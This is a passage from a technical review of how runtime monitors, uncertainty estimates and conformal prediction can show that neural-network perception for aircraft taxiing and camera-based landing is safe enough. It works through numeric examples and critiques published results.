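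A yes-or-no outlier node records whether a runtime monitor has flagged the image as unlike the training data. A flagged image is not good evidence of the aircraft's position, so the model relies more on its prediction. The team added this node because its earlier work had shown that unusual images easily misled the network.

The model predicts two seconds ahead by repeating the prediction for six steps of 0.33 seconds each, without any new images. The team chose two seconds based on the time the aircraft would need to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The claim that the aircraft is taxiing safely fails once the estimated chance of exceeding this limit reaches 30%. The aircraft's software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

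### How well the model detected excursions

The team built the model from about 37,000 images and tested it in a flight simulator, in conditions new to both the model and the taxiing network. The comparison uses sensitivity, which is how often a method is right when the aircraft is within 2 metres, and specificity, which is how often it is right when the aircraft is beyond 2 metres. For the taxiing system, the team checked whether the network's own estimate was above or below 2 metres.

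| Network trained in | Tested in | System: sensitivity | System: specificity | Bayesian model: sensitivity | Bayesian model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
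| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

Under an overcast midday sky, the network's estimates revealed only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was beyond the limit, while the Bayesian model detected 99% of them. However, the model also raised false alarms at a fifth of the safe moments. If the aircraft were beyond the limit at 50 of 1,000 moments, the model would catch nearly all 50 but also raise 190 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be real. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would often stop on the runway unnecessarily.

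These results are impressive, but the reason for them is not entirely clear. The Bayesian model includes a separate estimate from the image, made by decision trees trained with the true positions. Much of the model's advantage may come from this extra estimate. Testing the trees alone would show how much the rest of the model adds.

The table also measures only whether the alarms were correct, but a safety case needs the probabilities behind them to be accurate. A model that gave a 5% chance of an excursion at every safe moment and 35% at every unsafe one would score perfectly, even though its 35% should have been 100%.

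### The choice of threshold and limit

The 30% threshold rests on engineering judgement, with the aim of preventing runway excursions without stopping too often. A simple cost calculation shows what it implies. Let p be the chance that the aircraft is beyond the limit, L the cost of carrying on if it is, and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)S, which means p > S / (S + L)

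A threshold of 0.3 is right if S is three-sevenths of L, meaning that a needless stop is about 43% as bad as carrying on beyond the limit. That could be reasonable at 2 metres, where the aircraft may still have plenty of pavement on both sides, but the threshold would be far too lenient for leaving the runway. If leaving the runway were 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold should be about 0.001.

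The threshold may also be too high for the model's design. For inputs unlike those used to build it, the model gives a uniform distribution over the aircraft's position, which the team considers an advantage. If this means an equal probability for each of the nine ranges, the two outer ranges together get 2/9, or about 22%. The safety claim would then still hold when the model had no information about where the aircraft was. A separate rule for such inputs would solve this.

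The limit matters as much as the threshold, because a wider limit gives the same aircraft a higher probability of staying within it. A figure of 95% is therefore meaningless unless the limit is stated. Boeing's requirement in the tests by Fremont and colleagues was 1.5 metres, and the KBR team added a second limit of 1.43 metres at its partners' request. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper about how autonomous systems can assess their own abilities, calls such a benchmark a competency standard. The paper treats competency as meaningful only relative to this standard, which might come from a user, a company's policy, a design specification or a professional body.

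### Simpler monitors as an alternative

The model that computes the probability also needs validating. Its developers argue that it is simple enough to inspect and formally verify. This is plausible for the nine position ranges and the links between them, but less so for the 280 decision trees that process camera images.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, raises the same difficulty for runtime monitors in general, asking whether engineers can build monitors and safe backups that are easier to verify than the network. The presentation describes a taxiing system from the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, part of the same DARPA programme as the KBR work. Its main monitors use conventional algorithms:

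- A GPS monitor estimates the cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- A vision monitor finds the centreline by looking for edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it corrects the error that builds up in the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

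Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data and helps determine when the aircraft resumes normal taxiing after an intervention. The system can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops. Engineers use formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues these commands, along with a proof that the software is correct.

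To provoke failures, Collins used badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images and tested at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can work, but a few demonstrations cannot establish a failure rate. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also describes a demonstration of this approach. It starts from the position that current methods can neither verify nor certify aircraft systems with learned components.

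With such monitors, a safety case depends much less on the network's error rate and more on how often the monitors fail and whether they fail at the same time as the network. At a runway crossing, the vision monitor would probably fail together with the network, leaving GPS to keep the aircraft on course.

### Predicting the network's error

A runtime estimate can only be as accurate as the information it takes from the current image. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) tried to predict how wrong the taxiing network would be on each image. They first presented this work in 2019, before the Bayesian model. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from similar known cases and gives the uncertainty of the estimate.

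The method needs some images for which the network's error is known. With one such image, the calculation is short. Suppose the error on that image was e, the correlation between it and a new image is k, and errors typically have a standard deviation of σ around zero. The prediction for the new image is then

expected error = k × e

standard deviation = σ × √(1 − k²)

If e is 0.5 metres, σ is 1 metre and the images are very similar (k = 0.9), the expected error is 0.45 metres with a standard deviation of 0.44 metres. The chance that the network's estimate is within 1 metre of the true value is then about 90%. If the images instead have little in common (k = 0.1), the expected error is close to zero, but the standard deviation rises to 0.99 metres and the chance falls to about 68%.

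Comparing whole images would take too much computation, so the team compared the features the network extracts from them. The team trained the network on clear midday images and the Gaussian process on 600 images from clear and overcast middays. On further images from those conditions, 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. The ideal figures are 68% and 95%, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as they should have been.

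The predicted uncertainty was noticeably larger in fog and at 6 pm, which suggests it could serve as a warning of distribution shift. But the uncertainty also rose for about the first 350 images of one clear midday run, and some errors there lay outside even the wider bounds. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that their 600 images did not cover those conditions well enough.

They left open how a network's error translates into a probability for the whole aircraft. The later Bayesian model addressed this question and replaced the Gaussian process with decision trees, which need less computation.

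### Averaging over all operations

These runtime estimates describe one aircraft at one moment, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a function needs an average over the operations it will perform. The simplest way to estimate that average is to run many simulations. *SAVER* needs 381 runs to estimate the probability that the taxiing aircraft ends up within 1 metre of the centreline, with an error of at most 0.1 and 99.9% confidence. That margin of error is small enough to check a requirement of 90%, but far too large to check a limit of one failure in a million.

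*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* calculates the probability rather than estimating it by sampling. The researchers ran the TaxiNet network on 11,108 images and counted how often it chose the right range of headings or positions. It was right 95.7% of the time when the heading was in one range, but only 51.6% in another. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of these results. A program called a model checker followed every possible sequence of aircraft positions and added up the probabilities of the sequences in which the aircraft left the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centreline. The researchers also calculated a confidence interval, because a table based on a limited number of images is uncertain.

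The method can handle very small probabilities, but it draws an independent error at each step. Real errors often persist from one image to the next, so the aircraft may be more likely to leave the taxiway than calculated. The same problem affects the paper's proposed safeguard, which rejects suspicious images and stops the aircraft after several rejections in a row. It rejects 17.9% of images. If rejections were independent, three in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time, but they would be much more common when consecutive images are nearly identical.

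The calculation also assumes that the images seen in service follow the same distribution as the test images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make that distribution an explicit part of the estimate. They call it the operational profile. Their method divides all possible inputs into small cells and calculates

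λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. This is the same weighted average that explains why TaxiNet's failure rate depends on how many departures an operator has at dawn. What the method adds is a way to estimate both factors, with their uncertainty. It estimates the shares from operating data and the error probabilities by testing small random changes to the inputs in each cell.

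Suppose there are only two kinds of input, with these estimates and standard deviations:

| Input | Share of inputs | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.001 ± 0.0005 |
| Low sun | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The estimate of λ is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. Combining the uncertainties with the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0015, so with 97.5% confidence λ is below 0.0059 + 1.96 × 0.0015, or about 0.009. Nearly half of the variance comes from not knowing exactly how often the sun is low. Removing that part would require better records of operating conditions, not more testing of the network.

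The published results suggest that the method may underestimate λ. In the main example, which classifies points in a square, Dong and colleagues estimate λ at 0.0049, while the classifier got 1.8% of its test points wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the test error is also an estimate of λ, and it is nearly four times as high. The treatment of cells without data probably contributes to this gap. In those cells, the method takes the classifier's majority answer as the truth, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong appears to have no errors. TaxiNet fails consistently in this way at the runway crossing.

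The paper's upper bound for λ, 0.004899, also looks too low. It fits the formula only if the figure in the variance column, 0.000004, is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

For photographs, there are far too many cells to test them all, so the method compresses the images to a few features and tests a random sample of cells. Dong and colleagues tried it on underwater and ground vehicles, not on aircraft.

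### Asking whether a mission will succeed

The operator of a small drone may want a forecast for the next flight rather than an average over all flights. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fixed-wing drone, with a 2.6-metre wingspan, that had one minute to visit up to six targets. A neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random commands predicted how the drone would respond to its controls. A planner then chose the commands with the best predicted result.

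Before a mission, the system simulates it 25 times and compares the outcomes with the operator's minimum, z*. It then calculates

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) × P(z), over outcomes z that meet the minimum

L = Σ (z* − z) × P(z), over outcomes z that fall short

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the operator would see it as a label from "very bad" to "very good".

| Question | Calm air | Wind of 7 m/s |
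|---|---|---|
| At least 40% of the battery left? | Very good | Very bad |
| First target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| At least three targets? | Very good | Even chance |
| At least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The answers are sensible, but the score is not a probability. Suppose a drone visits one target in 20% of simulations, two in 20%, three in 50% and four in 10%. If the minimum is three, U is 0.7 and L is 0.6, so the score is 0.08, which counts as an even chance. If another drone visits three targets in 60% of simulations and none in 40%, its score is −0.33, or "bad". Both drones meet the minimum in 60% of simulations, but the second scores lower because it falls further short when it fails. That may well be what an operator cares about, but the score cannot serve as an estimate of the failure probability in a safety case.

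The labels also hide important differences. In the wind, the drone sometimes took almost the whole minute to reach its first target, yet the label for reaching it within 20 seconds was the same as in calm air. With only 25 simulations, a failure that happens in one flight in ten could never appear. Conlon and colleagues also had no separate set of real flights to check the forecasts against.

A forecast made before take-off can become wrong if the weather or the task changes. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes comparing predictions with observations during the mission and reassessing when they diverge. Ground robots can stop while they reassess, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. The 25 simulations took about 47 seconds on a laptop, which is most of the mission's length.

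### From an estimate to a safety case

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how a safety case for taxiing could use measurements from service. Its example starts with a target of at most one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations. It then traces the events that could lead to an excursion, such as a hidden centreline that causes the aircraft to drift, and the barriers that should interrupt them, including emergency braking and a switch to backup perception. Suppose the centreline is hidden in 1% of operations, the switch to backup perception fails in 1% of those cases, and braking fails in 1% of the cases that remain. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

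Each barrier has its own limit, which the operator can check by counting failures, such as how often the system failed to disengage the learned perception when it should have. This is much more informative than counting excursions, because an aircraft type with exactly the permitted risk would have two or more excursions in a million operations about 26% of the time, and one with twice the permitted risk would have at most one about 41% of the time.

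Dividing the target between conditions also takes care. In Denney and Pai's example, the overall target is one excursion per million operations, and 10% of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in low visibility. The limit for these becomes one excursion in 100,000, so they alone could account for every excursion the target allows, leaving no allowance for the other 90%.

These counts are mainly meant to detect what Denney and Pai call practical drift. To get aircraft off a busy runway sooner, an operator might allow them to stray further from the centreline in good weather, or wait longer before disengaging the learned perception. When nothing goes wrong, the looser practice becomes normal and others adopt it, although the safety case no longer describes how the aircraft operate. A rise in barrier failures can reveal the added risk before an aircraft leaves the runway, because these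 failures happen far more often than excursions.

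## Measuring whether a system detects its own errors

Satellite navigation sometimes gives a wrong position, for instance because a satellite's clock jumps or someone transmits false signals. Aircraft still rely on it because the receiver checks the satellites' signals against one another and warns the crew when they disagree. Some researchers want to judge learned functions by the same standard, allowing errors as long as a warning comes in time for the pilot or another instrument to take over. This standard suits neural networks well because nobody can guarantee that a network will never misread an image, but a separate check may catch many of the misreadings. Losing an estimate is also usually less dangerous than following a wrong one.

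### False alarms and missed detections

A runtime monitor typically computes a score for each estimate and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can err by rejecting a sound estimate (a false alarm) or by accepting a dangerously wrong one (a missed detection). *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies two further terms from satellite navigation, availability and integrity risk, to landing by camera. Availability is the fraction of time the crew can safely use the system. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without an alarm. The alert limit is the largest error that safe operation can tolerate.

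Suppose that 100 of 10,000 position estimates are dangerously wrong. The monitor's scores follow a bell curve around 0 for sound estimates and around 3 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If availability is the share of estimates that the monitor accepts, three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections | Availability | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
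| 1 | 1,571 | 2 | 83% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 225 | 16 | 97% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 13 | 50 | 99% | 0.50% |

Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Only a score that separates the two curves further can do that. Integrity risk also depends on how often faults occur. If only 10 of the 10,000 estimates were wrong, the same monitor would give one tenth of the risk at every threshold.

The trade-off between missed faults and false alarms can be much worse in practice. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for slightly chipped drone propellers. Its false alarm rate is 20.4% when the threshold is set to detect 80% of the damage, and 69.4% when it is set to detect 95%. The paper describes 20.4% as acceptable because a missed fault is more serious than a false alarm, but a landing aid that withdrew from a fifth of healthy approaches would be of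 little use. The paper also reports detecting at least 81% of the damage with only 5% false alarms. That is impossible on the test reported in its table, so the two results probably come from different ways of splitting the data.

### Predicting runway corners with their uncertainty

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the most complete published example of such a monitor for camera-based landing. A neural network receives a 224-by-224-pixel crop of the camera image that contains the runway. For each of the four runway corners, it computes a coarse map of likely locations and takes their weighted average to get coordinates finer than a pixel. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. A second program then searches for the aircraft position and attitude from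 which the real corners would appear closest to the predicted ones, giving less weight to uncertain corners.

Nobody labels images with the right standard deviation, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. The loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, does this. For one coordinate with true value y, predicted value μ and stated standard deviation σ, it is

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

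If the prediction is off by 2 pixels, the loss is 7.3 for a σ of 0.5, 1.2 for a σ of 2 and 2.3 for a σ of 10. The loss is smallest when the stated uncertainty matches the size of the error. The formula printed in the paper counts the log σ term twice, and training with it would make the standard deviations too small by a factor of about 1.4. The team found them too small by only about 20%, so the extra term may be a misprint.

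The team checked calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors, by counting how many errors fell within the stated ranges, much as Asaadi and colleagues did for taxiing. A forecaster who gives the same yearly average chance of rain every day is also well calibrated, so the team also measured sharpness, which is how small the stated standard deviations are. These were typically about 1 pixel. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels for three versions of the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for versions with a conventional output layer.

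These errors may be optimistic because the team split its images into training and validation sets at random. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that images of the same runway are too similar for a random split. A later landing network by Valentin and colleagues (2026) had a mean error of 1.6 pixels on its training images and 4.4 pixels on its test images.

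A system can score very well on one measure of calibration even when its stated uncertainties are wrong for many individual images. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), by a mostly Airbus team, adds uncertainties to an already trained detector without changing its predictions. Its coverage measure takes regions meant to contain 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the true positions, and averages the gap between the intended and actual shares. Another measure groups the predictions by stated uncertainty and compares the stated and actual error sizes within each group. On photographs of people, one existing method was off by only 1.4 percentage points on the first measure but by 35% on the second.

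On Airbus's landing images, the new uncertainties fitted the corner errors well. They fitted the resulting aircraft positions less well, because small pixel errors grow nonlinearly at long range and because the calculation treats the camera's lens and mounting as exactly known. A more serious problem appeared in fog at Charlotte airport, where the detector failed in several frames and the stated uncertainty did not consistently rise. The position estimate feeds a filter that blends several sensors according to their stated uncertainty, so a wrong estimate with a low stated uncertainty could make the combined position less accurate.

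### Checking the corners against the shape of the runway

Because a network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, the 2025 landing system has a second check. It adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to check their signals for consistency. The check needs more measurements than unknowns because the extra measurements make it possible to detect an inconsistency.

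A smaller problem shows how it works. Suppose that each of three runway features gives a separate estimate of the aircraft's sideways position, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The estimates are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.8 metres. The best single position is their mean, 0.2. The residuals, which are the differences from that position, are 0.3, −0.9 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 1.26. If the stated standard deviations are right and nothing is wrong, the chance of a sum larger than t is

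e^(−t/2)

A sum above 1.26 therefore occurs 53% of the time, so a value of 1.26 does not justify an alarm. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires a threshold of 23.0.

Now suppose the network misreads the third feature by 6 metres, so the estimates are 0.5, −0.7 and 6.8. The mean moves to 2.2 and the squared residuals add up to 32.5. A sum this large would occur by chance about once in 11 million cases, so the monitor rejects the estimate without using the true position.

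The landing system does the same with eight measurements (two coordinates for each corner) and six unknowns (three for position and three for attitude). It has two more measurements than unknowns, as in the small example, so the same formula gives the false alarm rate. Valentin and colleagues found that the residuals on ordinary images closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then recreated a real mistake by the network, which had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The residuals for the altered cases were clearly separate from the ordinary ones.

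That is good evidence for one large, artificial fault. The paper gives no missed-detection rate, and smaller faults would be harder to separate. (The printed algorithm also has its last comparison the wrong way round and would reject the most ordinary residuals, although the text describes the test correctly.)

The test also depends on the network's stated uncertainties. If the network doubled all its standard deviations, the sum in the faulty example would fall by a factor of four, from 32.5 to 8.1, and the test would miss the fault. The paper recommends slight underconfidence to keep the test sensitive, but its formula implies that underconfidence makes the test less sensitive.

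A low false alarm rate per image can still mean false alarms on a noticeable share of approaches. An approach from 3 nautical miles at 70 metres per second takes about 80 seconds, and the network processes at least 30 images per second. At one false alarm per 100,000 images, about 2.4% of approaches would have a false alarm if the images were independent. The real figure is probably lower because the images are not independent, but a single rejected image still should not be enough to end an approach.

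### Bounding the errors that escape

An estimate that passes the test can still contain a fault. Satellite navigation therefore also uses a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has escaped detection. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system declares itself unavailable. Bruvik and colleagues derived one for runway corners:

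protection level = g × λ + k × σ

Here g is how far the worst fault moves the position for each unit it adds to the residual, and λ is the largest residual that a fault can cause and still go undetected with the permitted probability. The second part is a margin for ordinary noise.

In the three-feature example, a fault in one feature moves the position by a third of its size and adds 0.82 of its size to the residual, so g is 0.41. With the paper's allowance of one undetected dangerous error in 100,000, and a one in 10,000 chance that any given feature is faulty, λ is about 6.9. The fault part is 2.8 metres and the noise part is 2.6 metres, so the protection level is about 5.4 metres. If the alert limit were 4 metres, the function would be unavailable even when all three features agreed perfectly.

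The results for landing are also discouraging. In a simulation using the four runway corners and 1 pixel of noise, the protection level along the approach path exceeded 700 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. The sideways and vertical levels ranged from 24 to 52 metres, on a runway 50 metres wide. Taking the aircraft's attitude from another instrument reduced the levels at 2 kilometres to below 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. Adding points along the runway edges, for a total of 30 instead of 4, cut the level along the path at 1 kilometre from over 400 metres to below 26.

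The figure of one faulty corner in 10,000 is an assumption, because there are no fault records for networks as there are for satellites. The paper also assumes that corners fail independently, but low sun or a wet runway could easily affect two together. With four corners, the test can handle only one faulty corner at a time, and the chance that some corner is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. If one in ten of these cases involved a second corner, double faults would occur 4 times in 100,000, four times the entire risk allowance.

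### Errors that agree with one another

The most serious weakness of a consistency check is that wrong measurements can be consistent. If all three features in the small example are off by 6 metres, the estimates become 6.5, 5.3 and 6.8. The squared residuals still add up to 1.26, as in the healthy case, but the position is 6 metres wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

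With four corners the problem is larger. Any combination of errors that looks like a movement of the aircraft changes the estimated position and leaves no residual. Six of the eight possible directions of error are of this kind, so the test can detect only the other two.

Parallel runways could cause such an error even in an ordinary image. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images in LARD 2.0, and the 2026 landing network needs a coloured mark in the corner of the image to show which runway to locate. If it located the neighbouring runway instead, and the two had the same length and width, all four corners would fit perfectly, but the estimated position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. Only information from outside the image, such as a satellite position or the landing clearance, could expose the mistake, and only if the cause of the mistake had not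 also affected that information.

### Three kinds of monitor on the same images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares monitors for an earlier step, in which a network draws a box around the runway. The intended operating range is a cone of approach positions with limits on attitude:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
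| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll and yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |

Only 64% of the original training images lay inside these limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training. They then built three monitors:

- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the table, using data from other sensors.
- The distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training data, as the outlier node in the taxiing model does. It measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejects an image if any value is extreme by the standard of the training set.
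- The model-scope monitor compares values from the network's last internal layer with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box that overlaps the runway too little. Safety gain is the share of all images that are wrong and rejected, residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted, and availability cost is the share that are correct and rejected. The last column below is derived from these scores.

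| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

As the paper emphasises, the three monitors together reject about half of the wrong images, and their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. But with all three, the system discards 41% of the images and is still wrong on 17.7% of those it keeps. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the 9.7% achieved. The domain and distribution monitors reject correct images almost as often as wrong ones. Only the model-scope monitor is clearly selective, rejecting 20% of the wrong images and 8% of the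 correct ones.

The first two monitors are meant to enforce limits, and most of these images were ordinary, so the researchers also degraded the images artificially at three levels of severity. The domain monitor could not detect the degradation because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same.

| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Wrong and accepted: distribution monitor | Correct and rejected: distribution monitor | Wrong and accepted: model-scope monitor |
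|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pixel noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

The distribution monitor catches every error under mild noise, but only because it rejects 99.8% of the images. Rejecting so many may be tolerable if such noise is rare. Frosted blur, like a view through frosted glass, is the worst case. It nearly doubles the error rate, and even with both monitors, the system's output is wrong but accepted for 27.5% of images. The distribution monitor probably misses these errors because the blur barely changes the four properties it measures.

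### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of these monitors has a guaranteed detection rate. Conformal prediction offers a limited guarantee and works with any trained network. An engineer runs the network on labelled calibration images and measures the error on each. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the engineer takes the 90th smallest error. If that is 12 pixels, the method adds a 12-pixel margin to every future prediction.

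If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This argument requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to decide when to raise an alert so that the miss rate stays below a chosen value.

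*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to boxes drawn around runways. A later step crops the image to the box, so a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can ruin the position estimate. Two standard detectors scored about 97% and 98% by the usual measure of overlap. When the team counted only boxes that contained the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding conformal margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, raised them to between 53% and 57%.

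The team aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the runway and achieved 74% to 77%. The rate exceeded the target because the team divided the permitted 30% of misses equally among the four sides, which is cautious when one bad box often misses on several sides. But 70% is far below an aviation target. To permit only one miss in 100,000 by the same method, the team would need about 400,000 calibration images, because with fewer, the method would require a rank higher than the number of images.

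The guarantee is also limited to objects that the detector has found, as *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) points out. If a detector finds 90% of runways and the margins cover 90% of those, the system covers only 81% of all runways.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose that 10% of the calibration images show dawn, and that the margin is large enough for 45% of the dawn images and 95% of the others. Overall coverage is then the guaranteed 90%, but for an operator with half its landings at dawn, the same margin gives 70%. This distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the operator's images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar example of two groups to explain that too many easy cases in the calibration data make the margin too small.

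The guarantee can be restored if someone knows how the conditions have changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration image by how common its conditions are in service relative to the calibration set. In the dawn example, each dawn image would count 5 times and each other image 0.56 times, and the guarantee would hold again. This requires knowing the weights or estimating them accurately from many unlabelled images. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the relation between image and correct answer must also stay the same, and that the calibration data must include every kind of image that can occur in service. For example, weighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

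*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is small if the new data differ only slightly from the calibration data, and that giving recent data more weight helps when conditions drift slowly. For an image unlike anything in the calibration set, however, the bound on this loss is too loose to be useful.

### Monitoring the network's internal features

A network can give a confident answer for an image within the declared domain without having picked up any information about the runway. Valentin and colleagues (2026) try to detect this from the network's internal values. Their network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. They represent each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a set of 512 recurring ones, which they call atoms.

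They then sorted the atoms by how evenly each appeared across images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. They split the atoms at the median, labelling the more evenly spread half contentful and the other half, which appeared mainly in some sources, stylistic. In the examples they inspected, contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while stylistic atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

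The network's final layer placed 82% of its weight on contentful atoms. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the network is accurate. A version without pretraining placed 80% there, yet its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the pretrained network.

The monitor checks which atoms are active in an image. The fitting procedure selected 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful. Each selected atom can only raise the estimated probability that the image contains what the network needs, so an image in which none of them is active fails by default. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, so a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one 96% of the time.

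This result is impressive for such a simple rule, and a reviewer can inspect each of the 34 atoms. But an AUROC doesn't give the missed-detection rate at a particular threshold. If the scores of good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, then with this AUROC, a threshold that rejected 1% of good images would miss about 44% of bad ones.

The bad images were also unusually easy to detect, because the team made them by cropping the original pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect missing corners, but not that it can detect a wrong answer when the runway is in view, which is more dangerous for a landing aircraft. The team acknowledges that its sorting of atoms has a similar limit. If all four image sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful.

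### Disturbances that nobody included in the test

A monitor that learns from examples of bad images may detect only the kinds of defect in those examples. The atom monitor learned from crops without corners, so its score in fog or glare is unknown. A monitor can instead learn only from normal images and reject anything unusual, as the distribution monitor does. But someone has to choose which properties to measure, and checks on brightness, saturation, edges and entropy did not detect the frosted blur.

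The geometric check partly avoids this problem because it uses the known shape of the runway and needs no examples of faults. Combining it with a learned monitor seems sensible because the two have different weaknesses. A learned monitor might reject a strange image whose corners happen to fit, and the geometric check might reject a misplaced corner in an image that looks normal. But the false alarms also add up. In the runway comparison, the loss of availability rose from 6.6% with the best single monitor to 31.1% with all three.

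For a stricter test, a team could develop a monitor using noise and fog, then measure its missed detections on blur, glare and a dirty lens, none of which were used in development. Reporting the rate for each disturbance separately would also be more useful than reporting an average. The distribution monitor leaves an average of 12.3% of images wrong and accepted across the four degradations in the table above, but 0% for mild noise and 32.7% for frosted blur.

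## Why regulators ask for a body of evidence and not one score

Aviation regulators would not approve a learned function based on a single measure, because each measure depends on facts that only other evidence can establish. A test score is useful only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter in service, and even then it can obscure failures that cluster in one condition, as TaxiNet's failures did in the early morning. A proof about how a network behaves in fog applies only if the network on the aircraft is the one that engineers verified. Regulators also want to know what the function is for, where its data came from, how the developers trained and tested it, and how the operator will notice if it gets worse.

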